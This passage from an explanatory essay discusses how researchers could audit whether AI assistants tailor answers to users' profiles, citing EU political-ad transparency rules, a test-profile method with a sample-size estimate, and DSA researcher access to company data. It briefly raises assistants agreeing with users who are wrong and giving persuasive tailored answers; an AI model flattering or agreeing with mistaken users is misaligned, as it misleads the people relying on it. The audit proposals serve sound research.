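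The European Union is building a public repository that will keep each online political ad, along with its transparency notice, for seven years after the ad last appeared. Companies that provide political advertising services must also answer requests for information from vetted researchers, journalists, civil society groups, political actors and election observers, normally within a month. This access lets them compare the versions when a party words its ads differently for different groups.

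Assistants can't simply copy this model, because publishing people's conversations would expose the personal information that many of them want to protect. Researchers could instead create test profiles, ask the same questions with and without them, and publish how often the answers change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in a recommendation that an assistant makes about half the time, they would need roughly

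0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

answers with the profile and as many without it. No ordinary user would do this, but a research group easily could. The same method could estimate how often an assistant agrees with people who are right and with people who are wrong.

Test profiles can't fully imitate years of someone's conversations, so researchers would also need data from the companies. From January 2027, the DSA will allow vetted researchers to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, such as effects on elections or mental health. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites. Whether researchers can use this right to study how ChatGPT's memory shapes its answers may depend on how regulators treat the chat function.

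Publishing an audit wouldn't make a tailored answer less persuasive to the person reading it. It would protect that person only if the company changed the assistant, either by choice or because a regulator or the threat of losing customers forced it to.
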